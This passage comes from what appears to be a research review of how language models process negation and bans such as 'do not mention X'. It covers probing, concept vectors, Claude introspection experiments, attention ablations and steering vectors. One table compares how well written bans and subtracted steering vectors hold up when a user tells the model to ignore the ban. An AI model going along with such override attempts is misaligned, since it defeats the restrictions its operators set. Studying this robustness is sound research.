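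The unrelated ban is a better comparison, but it was possible for only seven pairs, presumably because a prompt like "Describe an arctic environment. Do not mention flowers." contains no white bear to attend to. This comparison found no reliable difference in average attention (p = 0.55). Head 4 in layer 14 again ranked first, with 5.3 points more attention under the ban on the concept itself (p = 0.0057). That p-value is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama has 1,024 heads and about six would be expected to reach 0.0057 by chance even if none responded to the ban. It is somewhat reassuring that the same head ranked first in both comparisons, but they share the same suppressed prompts, so they are not independent.

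Even if head 4 responds specifically to the banned concept, we can't infer what it writes from its attention. It could lower the logit of X, pass information that X is forbidden to later components, or promote X. We can't infer this from the head's location either, because Mann and colleagues found both strong suppressors and strong amplifiers in the middle layers of the closely related Llama 3 8B Instruct.

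### A small shift in the answers

If the banned concept remained active, it might influence the answer without appearing in it. To test this, Ramnauth and Scassellati scored how similar each of Llama's answers was in meaning to the concept.

| Condition | Answers that name the concept | Average similarity | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 10.0% | 0.275 | 408 |
| Mentioned | 48.3% | 0.395 | 408 |
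| Suppressed | 0% | 0.284 | 375 |
| Indirectly suppressed | 0% | 0.282 | 380 |
| Unrelated ban | 12.3% | 0.299 | 408 |

In matched pairs, answers under the ban were 0.012 more similar to the concept than answers to prompts without the concept (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021). Mentioning the concept adds 0.120, ten times as much. The researchers interpret the increase under the ban as leakage, meaning that the concept shapes the answer even though the model avoids naming it.

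Comparison with an unrelated ban casts doubt on this. Answers were more similar to white bears under "Do not mention flowers" than under "Do not mention white bear", by 0.0115. Forbidding the concept therefore moved the answers away from it, relative to forbidding something else.

But neither comparison is quite fair, because the researchers removed answers that named the concept from the two suppressed conditions and kept them in the others. This is why the suppressed conditions have fewer than 408 answers and a leak rate of zero. In the other conditions, the answers that named the concept presumably raise the average similarity, which would hide some leakage in the first comparison and exaggerate the reversal in the second. Removing such answers from every condition would be a better test, though we can't predict its result.

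The removals also affect the estimate of how much suppression there was to study. If all 33 missing answers broke the direct ban, the model named the concept in about 8% of cases with the ban and in 10% without it. Llama would not have named the concept in most of these prompts even without the ban. The promoting pathway was hardly active to begin with, so the study could not have observed it fall much, whichever account is right. Applying these probes to Rana's high-pressure prompts would be a better test.

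A shift in meaning would also be weak evidence about mechanism. When the prompt ruled out self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. These are obvious topics when a request concerns self-harm and the answer can't name it. The model could be promoting them as replacements, or they could just be the next-ranked candidates.

### Telling Claude not to think about something

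A cleaner design measures activity while the model writes something unrelated to X. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses this design. The prompt gives Claude an ordinary sentence to copy, tells it to write nothing else, and adds either "Think about aquariums while you write the sentence" or "Don't think about aquariums while you write the sentence". The visible answer is therefore the same in both cases.

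To measure how strongly the model represented aquariums, Lindsey first built a concept vector. He recorded the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about aquariums", just before the answer, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words:

$$v_X = h(X) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w} h(w)$$

He then computed the cosine similarity between $v_X$ and the model's activation at each token of the copied sentence. As a baseline, he did the same with the vectors of unrelated words that did not appear in the prompt.

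One experiment tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, on random combinations of 50 words and 50 sentences. Every model represented the word above the baseline when told to think about it. The representation was weaker when the models were told not to think about the word, but in most of them it was still above the baseline. It peaked at particular tokens of the sentence, with no obvious pattern.

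The difference between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the network and shrank towards the end. It was typically larger in older and less capable models. At the last layer, the word was still above the baseline in all the Claude 3 models, which could reflect a tendency to output it. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, it had returned to the baseline by then, so these models could represent the concept in their middle layers with little or no effect on what they wrote.

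A return to the baseline doesn't require anything to remove the concept. Cosine similarity depends on the direction of the whole activation:

$$\cos(h, v_X) = \frac{h \cdot v_X}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert v_X \rVert}$$

Suppose $v_X$ has length 1, and the activation has length 10 and a component of 3 along $v_X$. The similarity is then 0.3. If later layers add enough information about the next token to increase the activation's length to 30, without changing the component that represents aquariums, the similarity falls to 0.1. Lindsey proposes this effect as one explanation for the newer models, which may be more confident about the next word.

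Other prompts showed that the instruction matters, not only the negative wording. Promising a reward or threatening punishment for thinking about the word produced about the same difference as the direct instructions. Negative sentences that gave no instruction, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", produced much smaller differences from their positive versions, or none.

The neutral baseline, however, doesn't control for the word's appearance in the prompt. It uses the same prompt but measures other words, which the prompt doesn't mention, so an above-baseline score in the "don't think" case could come from the mention of the word, as in the probing study.

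Lindsey speculates about a mechanism that would fit this. Some attention heads probably look back at earlier text indiscriminately and carry a trace of any word in the prompt to later positions. The instruction might change how much they carry. To do this, the model might mark the words as worth attending to, or not, by adding a signal to their keys that attracts or repels attention. Lindsey suspects that models learned this to talk about a topic on request, and that thinking about a topic uses the same mechanism. In the terms used here, the marking would be a controller that acts upstream, much like the S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. None of this has direct experimental support yet.

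### A baseline with no instruction

A later study from Anthropic compared the instructions with prompts that contained none. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a new way of reading activations, the Jacobian lens. The logit lens treats an early activation as if it were the final one. The Jacobian lens first corrects for what the later layers usually do to it, using the matrix

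$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$J_\ell$ is the effect that a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ has on the final activation at the same or a later position $t'$, averaged across 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's output step ranks the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

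Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to copy an unrelated sentence while either thinking about a target, such as a member of a category or the answer to a sum, or ignoring it. They counted how often the target became the top-ranked word at any layer and position. This happened in a substantial fraction of trials when Claude was told to think about the target, much less often but still sometimes when it was told to ignore the target, and almost never without either instruction.

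Telling the model to ignore a concept makes the concept more active than giving no instruction does, which the researchers compare to the white bear effect. But they also found that simply mentioning a concept can activate it almost as strongly as an explicit instruction to focus on it. Compared with a mention, the instruction to ignore a concept seems to make it less active, as a working instruction should. "Don't think about X" reduced the activity less than the various ways of saying "ignore" did.

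*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar abilities in most of the 25 open models it tested, which had between 4 billion and 744 billion parameters. These models could start representing a concept when instructed, stop, and set its strength to a given level, but they could not restrict it to a chosen layer and their timing was imprecise. Braun and colleagues asked Show-o2 to think about a bicycle while copying a sentence, and the activation at the word "the" produced a picture of a bicycle in all three attempts. It never did so when the prompt named a rose instead or gave no such instruction. They did not test telling the model not to think about something.

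These experiments avoid averaging over the words of the ban, but they study a different task. Claude would not have written "aquariums" in the middle of a sentence about a clock anyway, so it had no answer to suppress. A model may use different mechanisms to stop representing a word on request and to stop itself from saying one.

### Readable information and used information

Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that their results, like other probing results, are correlational. The results don't establish whether the persisting concept helps the model comply or merely accompanies compliance.

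Gurnee and colleagues measured how large the gap between readable and used information can be. They built concept vectors as Lindsey had and split each into two parts. The first combined up to 16 of the directions that the Jacobian lens associates with words, and the second was the remainder. The word-related part made up only 6–7% of the vector's variance (the median across concepts and layers).

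They then asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the vector for its choice with the vector for another item, such as soccer with rugby. The new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they used only the word-related part, and in 5% when they used only the remainder, scaled to the same size. This smaller effect disappeared when they stopped the remainder from reactivating the word-related part in later layers.

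Most of a concept vector therefore had almost no influence on which word the model reported. So in the earlier experiment, cosine similarity with the whole vector could have stayed above the baseline because of the 93%. A probe has the same weakness, since its training rewards any direction that separates the examples, whether or not later components use it.

Gurnee and colleagues defined the word-related directions by their average effect on the model's output, so some advantage in a naming task was to be expected. The remainder may also matter for other things, perhaps including checking whether the answer complies with a ban. They tested which concept the model names, but not how a prohibition keeps it from naming one.

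### What an intermediate level of activity can mean

Both groups of experiments found that a concept under a negative instruction is usually more active than one that was never mentioned, and less active than one the model has to use. This result is consistent with both accounts. As in the toy example from the beginning, weaker promoters in a shared pathway and a separate active suppressor can leave X at exactly the same level, so we can't distinguish the two by measuring X after they have acted.

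Measuring X at successive layers could better distinguish the two mechanisms. If a suppressor removed X late, X should first reach the level it has without the ban and then drop. If the instruction weakened the promoters, X should never reach that level. In Claude, the difference between "think" and "don't think" appeared in the second half of the network, which looks more like the model bringing in the concept less strongly than building it fully and then removing it. This is weak evidence, because averages over many words, sentences and tokens could easily hide a brief rise and fall.

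The model might also keep X active to check its answer against it, as Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest. This resembles the monitoring process in Wegner's theory. Gurnee and colleagues observed that when Claude failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, the word "damn" appeared in the Jacobian lens. This makes the suggestion more plausible, because some part of the model seems to register the failure.

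However, monitoring would not require X to be active throughout the answer. The copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small needs a representation of the word at the current position only when the word is becoming likely. The rest of the time, the copy in the prompt is enough. A monitor of this kind would be inactive while Claude copied a sentence about a clock, so the low activity that researchers measured there would need another explanation.

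The simplest explanation is that the model has read the word and some attention heads carry a trace of it forward. This accounts for most of the probing results, including the high scores at layer 0, and for the finding that a bare mention can be almost as effective as an instruction to focus. The instruction could still have an effect by reducing how much of the trace reaches later positions. This combination seems the most likely explanation for the copying experiments, and it is closer to a controller acting on a shared pathway than to a separate suppressor. But it describes how strongly a model holds a concept in the background, and an answer the model was about to give may have much stronger support.

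Erasing the remaining activity during the answer would most clearly distinguish the three interpretations. If the activity is a remnant of the pathway that promotes X, erasing it should make X even less likely. If it belongs to a monitor that the model relies on, erasing it should make X more likely. If it is only a trace of reading, erasing it should make little difference.

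## How models compute "not Y"

Sentences containing "not" are easier to study than topic bans because researchers can use pairs of prompts that differ by one word and have known answers. Zhou and colleagues used such pairs to test whether models suppress what "not" excludes, or build a representation of "not Y" and promote words that fit it. For example, a model should complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with "dog" rather than "frog".

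### Models that respond to "not" and still answer "frog"

The dataset contains 648 pairs of prompts. The researchers wrote 81 questions by hand, used GPT-4 to double that number, and phrased each question in four ways. The affirmative prompt in each pair has "indeed" in place of "not". They tested six open base models of roughly 7 billion parameters to study mechanisms learned in pretraining, without the effects of later instruction training.

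Each pair has two single-token answers, $y_+$ for the affirmative prompt $P_+$ ("frog") and $y_-$ for the negated prompt $P_-$ ("dog"). A model is accurate on a prompt if the right answer has the higher logit of the two. Sensitivity requires less. If $\Delta(P) = \ell_P(y_-) - \ell_P(y_+)$ is the lead of "dog" over "frog", a model is sensitive on a pair when

$$\Delta(P_-) > \Delta(P_+)$$

| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity |
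|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% |

Suppose "frog" has a logit of 10 and "dog" has a logit of 5 on the affirmative prompt, and adding "not" changes them to 8 and 7. The lead of "frog" shrinks from 5 to 1, so the model is sensitive to the negation, but it still answers "frog".

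Zhou and colleagues argue that models score near 50% on negated prompts because they are biased towards the affirmative answer, not because they guess. In saved versions of OLMo 2 from different points in its training, accuracy on these prompts fell sharply early on, then recovered and levelled off. A model that guessed would have stayed near 50% throughout.

Sensitivity is a generous measure because it counts any change in the right direction, however small. Part of the difference within a pair may also come from "indeed" strengthening "frog" rather than from "not". But the effect isn't an accident of scoring, because when the researchers replaced the answers with arbitrary tokens, the average change was as large as the real one less than 0.2% of the time. Still, a rise in $\Delta$ can come from a weaker "frog" or a stronger "dog", so sensitivity can't distinguish suppression from construction.

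### Late attention that promotes the wrong answer

To find out why sensitive models answer wrongly, Zhou and colleagues switched off attention with a method they call *attention sink* ablation. Attention heads with nothing useful to copy tend to attend to the first token of the text, which here is only a start marker. The researchers therefore let the last token of the prompt attend only to that marker and itself. This stops the affected heads from bringing in information from the rest of the prompt, while the MLPs keep working. The last token already gave these two positions 64% to 80% of its attention, so this method should disturb the model less than setting the heads' output to zero.

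They switched off attention in this way from one layer to the end of the network, trying each layer as the starting point. With the best starting layer, accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, to between 64.2% and 68.7%. That layer was always in the second half of the network (layer 17 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B), and accuracy on affirmative prompts stayed close to normal.

The paper concludes that late attention uses a shortcut, promoting "frog" because of its association with "amphibian", despite the "not". It calls the heads responsible shortcut heads, although the ablation covers whole layers and doesn't identify any individual head.

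The shortcut explains only part of the failures, because the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong without late attention. The reported improvement is probably a little too high, since the researchers chose the best layer using the same prompts they used to measure accuracy.

Shortcut heads belong to the promoting pathway, and they evidently still promote "frog" when the prompt contains "not an amphibian". This rules out a version of the shared-pathway account in which negation silences every promoter, but negation might still weaken them. Testing this would require measuring how much these heads add to the logit of "frog" on both prompts of a pair.

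Yoon and colleagues made a related comparison in Gemma 3 12B. In one head that retrieves the original answer, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer under negation, and from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated the original. Negation weakened this promoter in both cases, but less when the model failed to change its answer. Zhou's shortcut heads may also be promoters that negation weakens too little, but neither study tests this.

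Newer and larger models also fail this way. Yoon and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer under negation in 52% of the cases it had first answered correctly, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40%.

### How "not" reaches the answer position

Zhou and colleagues studied the mechanism mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They propose that attention heads first copy information about "not" to the last token of Y. Attention in the middle layers then carries a representation of "not Y" to the end of the prompt, where later MLPs turn it into an answer.

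The evidence for the first step comes from a classifier. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of Y, reduced it to two dimensions, and looked for the direction that best separated negated from affirmative prompts. By layer 4 the classifier was almost perfect. But this is a weak test of whether the model represents the meaning of the negation, because early attention may only have carried over the preceding word, which is "not" in one prompt and "indeed" in the other.

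*Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, by Tariq, Cong and colleagues, offers better evidence that models represent negation in general. They tested Gemma 2 27B on sentences with invented words so that it could not rely on familiar facts. They report that a small set of features in layer 10 responds to all of "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", and say that intervening on these features inverted the model's logical state. The features could act as a controller, but this doesn't show whether their signal weakens promoters, opposes them or strengthens an alternative.

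For the second step, Zhou and colleagues used two causal tests, both at the last token of the prompt. The first, their version of path patching, starts with a negated prompt that the model answers correctly. They replace the attention output in a few neighbouring layers with its value from the affirmative prompt, recompute the MLPs, and check whether "frog" becomes the model's more likely answer. The second test applies the attention sink ablation to a few neighbouring layers at a time.

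If patching makes the model prefer "frog", the cause could be the loss of information about "not Y" or new support for "frog" from the affirmative prompt. Ablation avoids this ambiguity because it only removes information. In both tests, the researchers compared the average logits of several right and wrong answers per prompt, so the results depended less on any one word.

Both tests pointed to the middle layers. In Llama, ablating attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while ablating it around layer 17, where the shortcut heads are, raised it. Ablating much later layers had little effect.

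These results show that attention near layer 14 matters, but they can't distinguish construction from suppression, because promoting "dog" and pushing down "frog" both increase the lead of "dog" over "frog".

Both tests also miss an important way a shared pathway could work, because the researchers fixed the attention weights in all other layers at their values from the original negated prompt. Suppose layer 14 carries a signal that makes later heads attend less to "amphibian". When the researchers remove the signal, those heads still attend as if it were there, so part of its effect goes unmeasured. The S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work by redirecting attention this way, and the weaker retrieval that Yoon and colleagues describe also comes mainly from changes in attention.

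### Counting promoted and suppressed words

The case for construction therefore depends on the output of the middle layers. Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the attention output of layers 10 to 18 on the negated prompts. Attention promoted "solid" for "not gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". They then had another language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, look for tokens that represented "not Y" among the ten that each layer promoted most strongly. It found at least one in more than 80% of examples.

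The researchers used the same procedure on the tokens whose logits the attention output lowered most. When Y was "Europe", these included "Europeans" and "european". The annotator found tokens related to Y in more than 30% of examples, so they conclude that the model uses both mechanisms but relies more on construction.

An annotator with nine layers to search, and ten tokens in each, has many chances to find a match. If it wrongly accepted a token in 15% of layers, and these errors were independent, it would find at least one match in

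$$1 - 0.85^9 = 0.77$$

or 77% of examples. An error rate of 5% per layer would give 37%. The annotator's instructions told it to leave out ambiguous cases, but they were fairly permissive in other ways. A worked example in the prompt accepts "commercial" and "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable".

Errors of this kind would probably be spread over the layers, but both counts peak at layer 14, where the effect in the causal tests was also largest. That agreement is more convincing than the totals. The researchers don't report a control in which the annotator answers the same question about tokens from the affirmative prompts. It would be a good one to run, because a sentence about gases might promote "solid" even when it contains "indeed a gas", just because the words are related.

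The difference between 80% and 30% is also a poor measure of how much each mechanism contributes. Far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", so a promoted token is more likely to count as a match. The annotator also sees only the ten tokens at each end of the ranking, from a vocabulary of more than 100,000. If attention lowered the logit of "frog" by 3 but lowered ten irrelevant tokens by slightly more, the count would miss the suppression.

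### What the later MLPs add

To identify the MLPs involved in the last step, Zhou and colleagues measured how much each component's output favoured "dog" over "frog", and how this changed between the affirmative and negated prompts:

$$C(x, P_-) - C(x, P_+)$$

Here $C(x, P)$ is component $x$'s contribution to the logit of $y_-$ minus its contribution to the logit of $y_+$. They similarly compared the normal negated run to a run with attention ablated. The MLPs that scored highly in both comparisons were in roughly layers 17 to 25.

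This score combines two logits, so different mechanisms can produce the same value. An MLP scores 4 if negation makes it add 4 more to the "dog" logit (replacement), subtract 4 from the "frog" logit (a separate suppressor), or stop adding the 4 it used to add to the "frog" logit (a weaker shared pathway).

The researchers analyzed what the MLPs write using sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a large learned set. They examined about 50 features for each of 20 prompts by hand and found 13 features, across 8 of the prompts, that promoted words fitting "not Y". One feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe" for operating systems that are not open source, and another promoted "metal" and "silver" for things that are not gases at room temperature.

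In the other 12 prompts, either a human reader could not interpret the features or the effect was in the part of the activation that the autoencoder did not reproduce. If the 20 prompts were a random sample, the true share with a recognisable promoting feature could be between about 22% and 61%. The tokens that the features suppressed were mostly uninterpretable, which the researchers take as evidence for construction. But autoencoder features may be easier to recognise by what they promote, and a weakened promoter would not appear as a suppressing feature.

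The choice of features can introduce a similar bias. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of negation in multilingual models, keeps the features whose activity increases most from affirmative to negated examples. This method can find a signal for "not" or a newly promoted alternative, but it can't find a feature that promotes Y and becomes less active under negation.

### Effects on the original answer and the alternative

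Yoon and colleagues measured the two answers separately, which avoids the problem of a combined score. In Gemma 3 12B, they took questions where negation had worked and set selected components to the values they had on the question without "not". The table gives the average changes in natural log-probability.

| Change to the negated run | Original answer | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Restore five attention heads | +3.44 | −2.34 |
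| Restore 256 MLP neurons | +4.05 | −2.47 |
| Restore both | +4.94 | −4.55 |
| Double the neurons' response to negation | −8.26 | −1.06 |

The last row is the most surprising. Its neurons seem to promote a favoured alternative such as "Paris", but strengthening their response made that alternative slightly less likely. Their main effect in this test was to make the original answer much less likely.

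This still doesn't show that they are separate suppressors. The researchers selected neurons by multiplying each one's change in activity by its estimated effect on the margin between the answers. A neuron that starts writing against "Madrid" scores high on this measure, and so does one that normally promotes "Madrid" but becomes less active. Splitting the 256 neurons into these two groups would directly test the two accounts.

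*How Language Models Compute Negation*, a study of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, gives more support to a shared pathway than to a separate mechanism. It reports that "not" first combines with the relation in the question (such as "capital of"), and this combined information reaches the final position in the middle-to-late layers. The model then shifts away from the original answer, partly by attending less to the subject. On this evidence, negation changes how the model recalls a fact rather than reversing the answer in a separate step at the end.

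### Negation in GPT-2 small

Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, looked for the heads involved in a much smaller model. They built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates, covering capitals, abilities, jobs and other subjects. For each pair they computed a Negation Effect Score:

$$\text{NES} = \log P(t \mid a) - \log P(t \mid n)$$

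where $t$ is a target word, $a$ is the affirmative beginning of the sentence and $n$ is the negated one. They treat a positive score as a failure.

That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the equation. If "fly" has a probability of 20% after "Birds can" and 2% after "Birds cannot", the score is 2.3. Negation made "fly" ten times less likely, which is suppression as defined here, yet the pair counts as a failure. In the capitals template, every pair had a positive score and the average was 2.04. The study reports this as a 100% failure rate, but it means that negation lowered the target's probability every time, typically by a factor of about 8. Some of that drop may be grammatical, since "not" changes which kinds of words can follow.

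The same problem affects the causal results. The most influential heads were in layers 4 to 6 of the model's 12, especially head 11 in layer 5 and head 4 in layer 4. When Mofael and colleagues zeroed the output of the top heads on negated sentences about abilities, the score rose, which they describe as weaker sensitivity to negation. But by the equation, a higher score means the target became less likely, so the heads had been supporting it. Replacing their output with its value from the affirmative sentence raised the score further. By the equation, then, the heads support the target more after "not" than without it, which is the opposite of what a suppressor or a weakened promoter would do.

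The effect nearly vanished on xNot360, a public set of 360 sentence pairs. Switching off the heads lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755, equivalent to changing the target's probability by less than 1%.

The GPT-2 study and the work on Llama both find that attention near the middle of the network is important, but they agree on little else. The GPT-2 score tracks only one word, so it can't be used to tell whether the model constructs an alternative. GPT-2 small may also be a poor model for studying this, since Tariq and colleagues found that it scored near chance on artificial tests of logical negation and relied on which words were present.

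### From "not Y" to "do not mention X"

A negated question requires an alternative answer, but "do not mention X" may not specify what to write instead. A model asked to describe an arctic landscape without white bears can write about ice, foxes or a lifeless scene, and the concept "not a white bear" is too broad to determine which.

Making a word less likely is enough to obey many bans, but not to answer a negated question. Yoon and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma 3 12B only to make the original answer less likely when the question was negated. On questions like those in its training, the model changed its answer almost every time, but only 54% of the new answers were of the right kind, such as a city when the question asked for one.

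Copy suppression can't act directly on "frog" in the prompt about amphibians, because the prompt never contains that word. A ban normally names the word it forbids, so direct suppression may play a larger part under bans than the 30% figure for negation suggests.

Distance and duration could matter too. "Not" stands next to Y and has to affect one answer, whereas a ban may be in a system message hundreds of words earlier and applies to every word the model writes afterwards. In addition, Zhou and colleagues studied base models, but the models that reliably obey bans were trained further to follow instructions, which might strengthen the mechanisms for negation or add others.

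The early steps seem the most likely to carry over from negation to bans. A model that reads "do not mention Paris" must connect the prohibition with "Paris", and it could do this the same way it connects "not" with "amphibian". The shortcut probably carries over too, because a ban doesn't remove the association between "France" and "Paris". In both tasks, failures become more common as the model's preference for the original answer grows, although every account predicts that.

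It would be better to compare the two tasks by which alternative the model gives. When Llama 2 could not say "Football", it usually gave the answer that had ranked next, "Tennis". Under negation, Yoon and colleagues found that models tend to favour the same few answers in each category, whatever the original was, and that they repeat the original more often when it is the favourite. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in only 34% of cases where the original was the favourite, compared with 53% of cases where it was not.

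If bans work like negation, a model should fail to avoid its first-choice city more often than other cities that were equally likely without the ban. If bans instead mainly suppress the forbidden word, being the first choice should make little difference, and the model should usually give its original second choice. Yoon and colleagues built an instruction-based version of their questions but left it out of the final benchmark, so they don't report this comparison.

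## Forbidding by prompt compared with intervening on activations

A ban could work by subtracting the forbidden concept from the model's activations. "Do not use X" would then have exactly the opposite effect of "use X". Researchers can subtract the concept themselves and compare the result with the effect of a written ban.

### Steering vectors

A *steering vector* is a vector that an experimenter adds to the residual stream to change what a model writes. To build one for an instruction, the experimenter usually runs $N$ requests with and without the instruction and averages the differences:

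$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i\right)$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ is the activation for request $i$ with the instruction, and $h_i$ is the activation at the same layer without it. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each request. The experimenter then adds a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model answers a new request, or subtracts it for the opposite effect.

Suppose the residual stream after the last layer had only two dimensions, one for the logit of X and one for the logit of its rival. As in the toy example from the beginning, the logits are 12 and 9 without an instruction. If the vector for "use X" is (6, 0), the vector for "do not use X" could be its opposite, (−6, 0), or at right angles to it, (0, 6).

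| Vector added | Logit of X | Logit of rival | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 9 | 0.95 |
| "Use X": (6, 0) | 18 | 9 | 0.9999 |
| "Do not use X", opposite: (−6, 0) | 6 | 9 | 0.05 |
| "Do not use X", right angle: (0, 6) | 12 | 15 | 0.05 |

The opposite vector reduces support for X, while the perpendicular vector promotes the rival, as expected under the replacement account. But subtracting the "use X" vector gives logits of 6 and 9 however the model's own ban works, so the success of subtraction doesn't show which kind of ban the model has.

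*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) discusses a theoretical result that all directions making a concept more likely are parallel if the model has learned the right odds between the concept and its complement. A direction that makes the concept less likely would then point the opposite way.

Vectors with the same effect can point in very different directions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) compares two methods of steering an image generator towards a smile or an anime style. The vectors from the two methods were almost at right angles (cosine similarity close to zero). So a right angle between two vectors is not good evidence that they work through separate mechanisms.

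### Vectors for including and excluding a word

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built vectors for including and excluding individual words, using Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini and Google's Gemma 2 2B. For each word, they took 20 requests, often unrelated to it, and added an instruction to include the word in the answer. The inclusion vector was the average change in activations at the last token of the prompt. They built exclusion vectors the same way, with instructions to leave the word out.

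They then applied the model's output step to the exclusion vectors to see which tokens the vectors promoted. These examples come from layer 30 of Phi-3, near the end of the network.

| Excluded word | Tokens promoted most |
|---|---|
| books | "books", "Books" |
| fish | "fish", "Fish", "marine" |
| water vapor | "water", "agua" |
| adult | "youth", "Children" |
| hypothesis | "instead", "invece" (Italian for "instead") |

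In seven of the paper's nine examples, the vector promoted the excluded word or close relatives of it. Adding such a vector made the model more likely to write the word it was meant to avoid. In the other two examples, the vector for "adult" promoted tokens that look like replacements, and the vector for "hypothesis" promoted tokens that look like a general signal to write something else.

Stolfo and colleagues therefore subtracted the inclusion vectors instead. In validation tests, this consistently excluded the word more often than adding exclusion vectors did, with a better balance between accuracy and repetitive text. On 117 test prompts, subtraction significantly reduced the use of unwanted words, both with and without a written ban. The paper gives the rates only in a plot. In one case, the prompt banned the word "step", but the model wrote "By following these steps". With the vector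 subtracted, it wrote "By following this comprehensive guide". Stronger subtraction worked more often but gradually lowered answer quality.

These results show that the two vectors are not exact opposites, at least for most of the words shown and at the layers and position that the researchers used. Adding one is therefore not the same as subtracting the other, so subtraction does not correctly describe what a written ban does there.

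### Mention and prohibition in the same vector

An exclusion vector can promote X even if the prohibition itself suppresses X. The researchers compared prompts that name X with prompts that don't, so the vector includes the effects of both naming X and prohibiting it. Suppose that naming X adds 4 to its logit, a request to use it adds another 2, and a prohibition subtracts 2. The inclusion vector then adds 6 to the logit, and the exclusion vector adds 2.

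A large effect from mentioning X would fit Ramnauth and Scassellati's finding that banned concepts remain readable in a model's activations. It would also help explain why some of Rana's successful bans raised the probability of X.

A different comparison would remove the mention. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes vectors that compare an attribute with its opposite from those that compare it with its absence:

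$$\delta_{\text{bi}} = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-} \qquad \delta_{\text{uni}} = \mu_{+} - \mu_{0}$$

Here $\mu_+$, $\mu_-$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations for the attribute, its opposite and its absence. Stolfo and colleagues used the second kind of comparison for both vectors. Comparing "use X" directly with "do not use X" would give 6 − 2 = 4 in the example, but researchers would still need prompts that merely mention X to find the effect of the prohibition alone.

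The choice of requests may also hide suppression. A model listing facts about Lionel Messi is unlikely to write "fish" anyway, so a copy-suppressing head like the one in GPT-2 small would have little to suppress and would add little to the average. The vector also comes from the last token of the prompt, so it can't capture suppression that starts only when the word becomes likely later in the answer. A fairer test would build exclusion vectors from prompts that make X likely, using activations from just before the model would write it.

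Stolfo and colleagues compare the vectors by the tokens they promote and how well they steer, but don't report the angle between them. Later studies instead measured how far instructions to think or not think about X each move activations in the direction of X. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested a vision-language model. While the model wrote a fixed sentence about a photo of something else, its activations were more aligned with X after "imagine a X" than after "do not think about a X" for 95–99% of concepts in layers 37 to 61. For an unrelated concept, this was true in only 35–59% of cases.

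Both prompts name X, so mentioning X can't by itself explain this difference. The difference doesn't determine the angle, because it would appear whether the prohibition pushed activations away from X, left them unchanged in that direction or moved them only slightly towards X. The Claude results in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* fit a slight movement towards X best, because most models still represented the word above the baseline when told not to think about it.

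### Written bans and trained vectors

Steering vectors can also be trained instead of computed by averaging activations. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors to make a model more likely to give answers containing a concept, then subtracted them to suppress it. They compared this with banning the concept in the system message. The scores run from 0 to 2 and combine how well the answer avoids the concept, how well it follows the rest of the request and how fluent it is.

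| Condition | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Written ban | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Vector subtracted | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| Written ban, user tries to override it | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Vector subtracted, user tries to override the ban | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The written ban worked better in ordinary use, but subtraction worked better when the user told the model to ignore the ban. The tests with override attempts used a different set of concepts, so only scores within the same test are comparable.

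The difference in robustness arises because a written ban works only if the model processes it and treats it as binding, which later text can change, whereas the experimenter applies a vector regardless of what the prompt contains. Both could still affect the same promoters, so this difference doesn't support one account over another.

### Three ways to forbid words in Taboo

In the game of Taboo, a player describes a target word without using a list of forbidden words, so that others can guess it. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two open models write descriptions for 194 Italian cards. The models were Gemma 3 4B and GPT-OSS-20B, which they tested with and without step-by-step reasoning. They compared three ways of forbidding words:

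- *Prompted ban.* The prompt lists the forbidden words and also rules out words with the same root.
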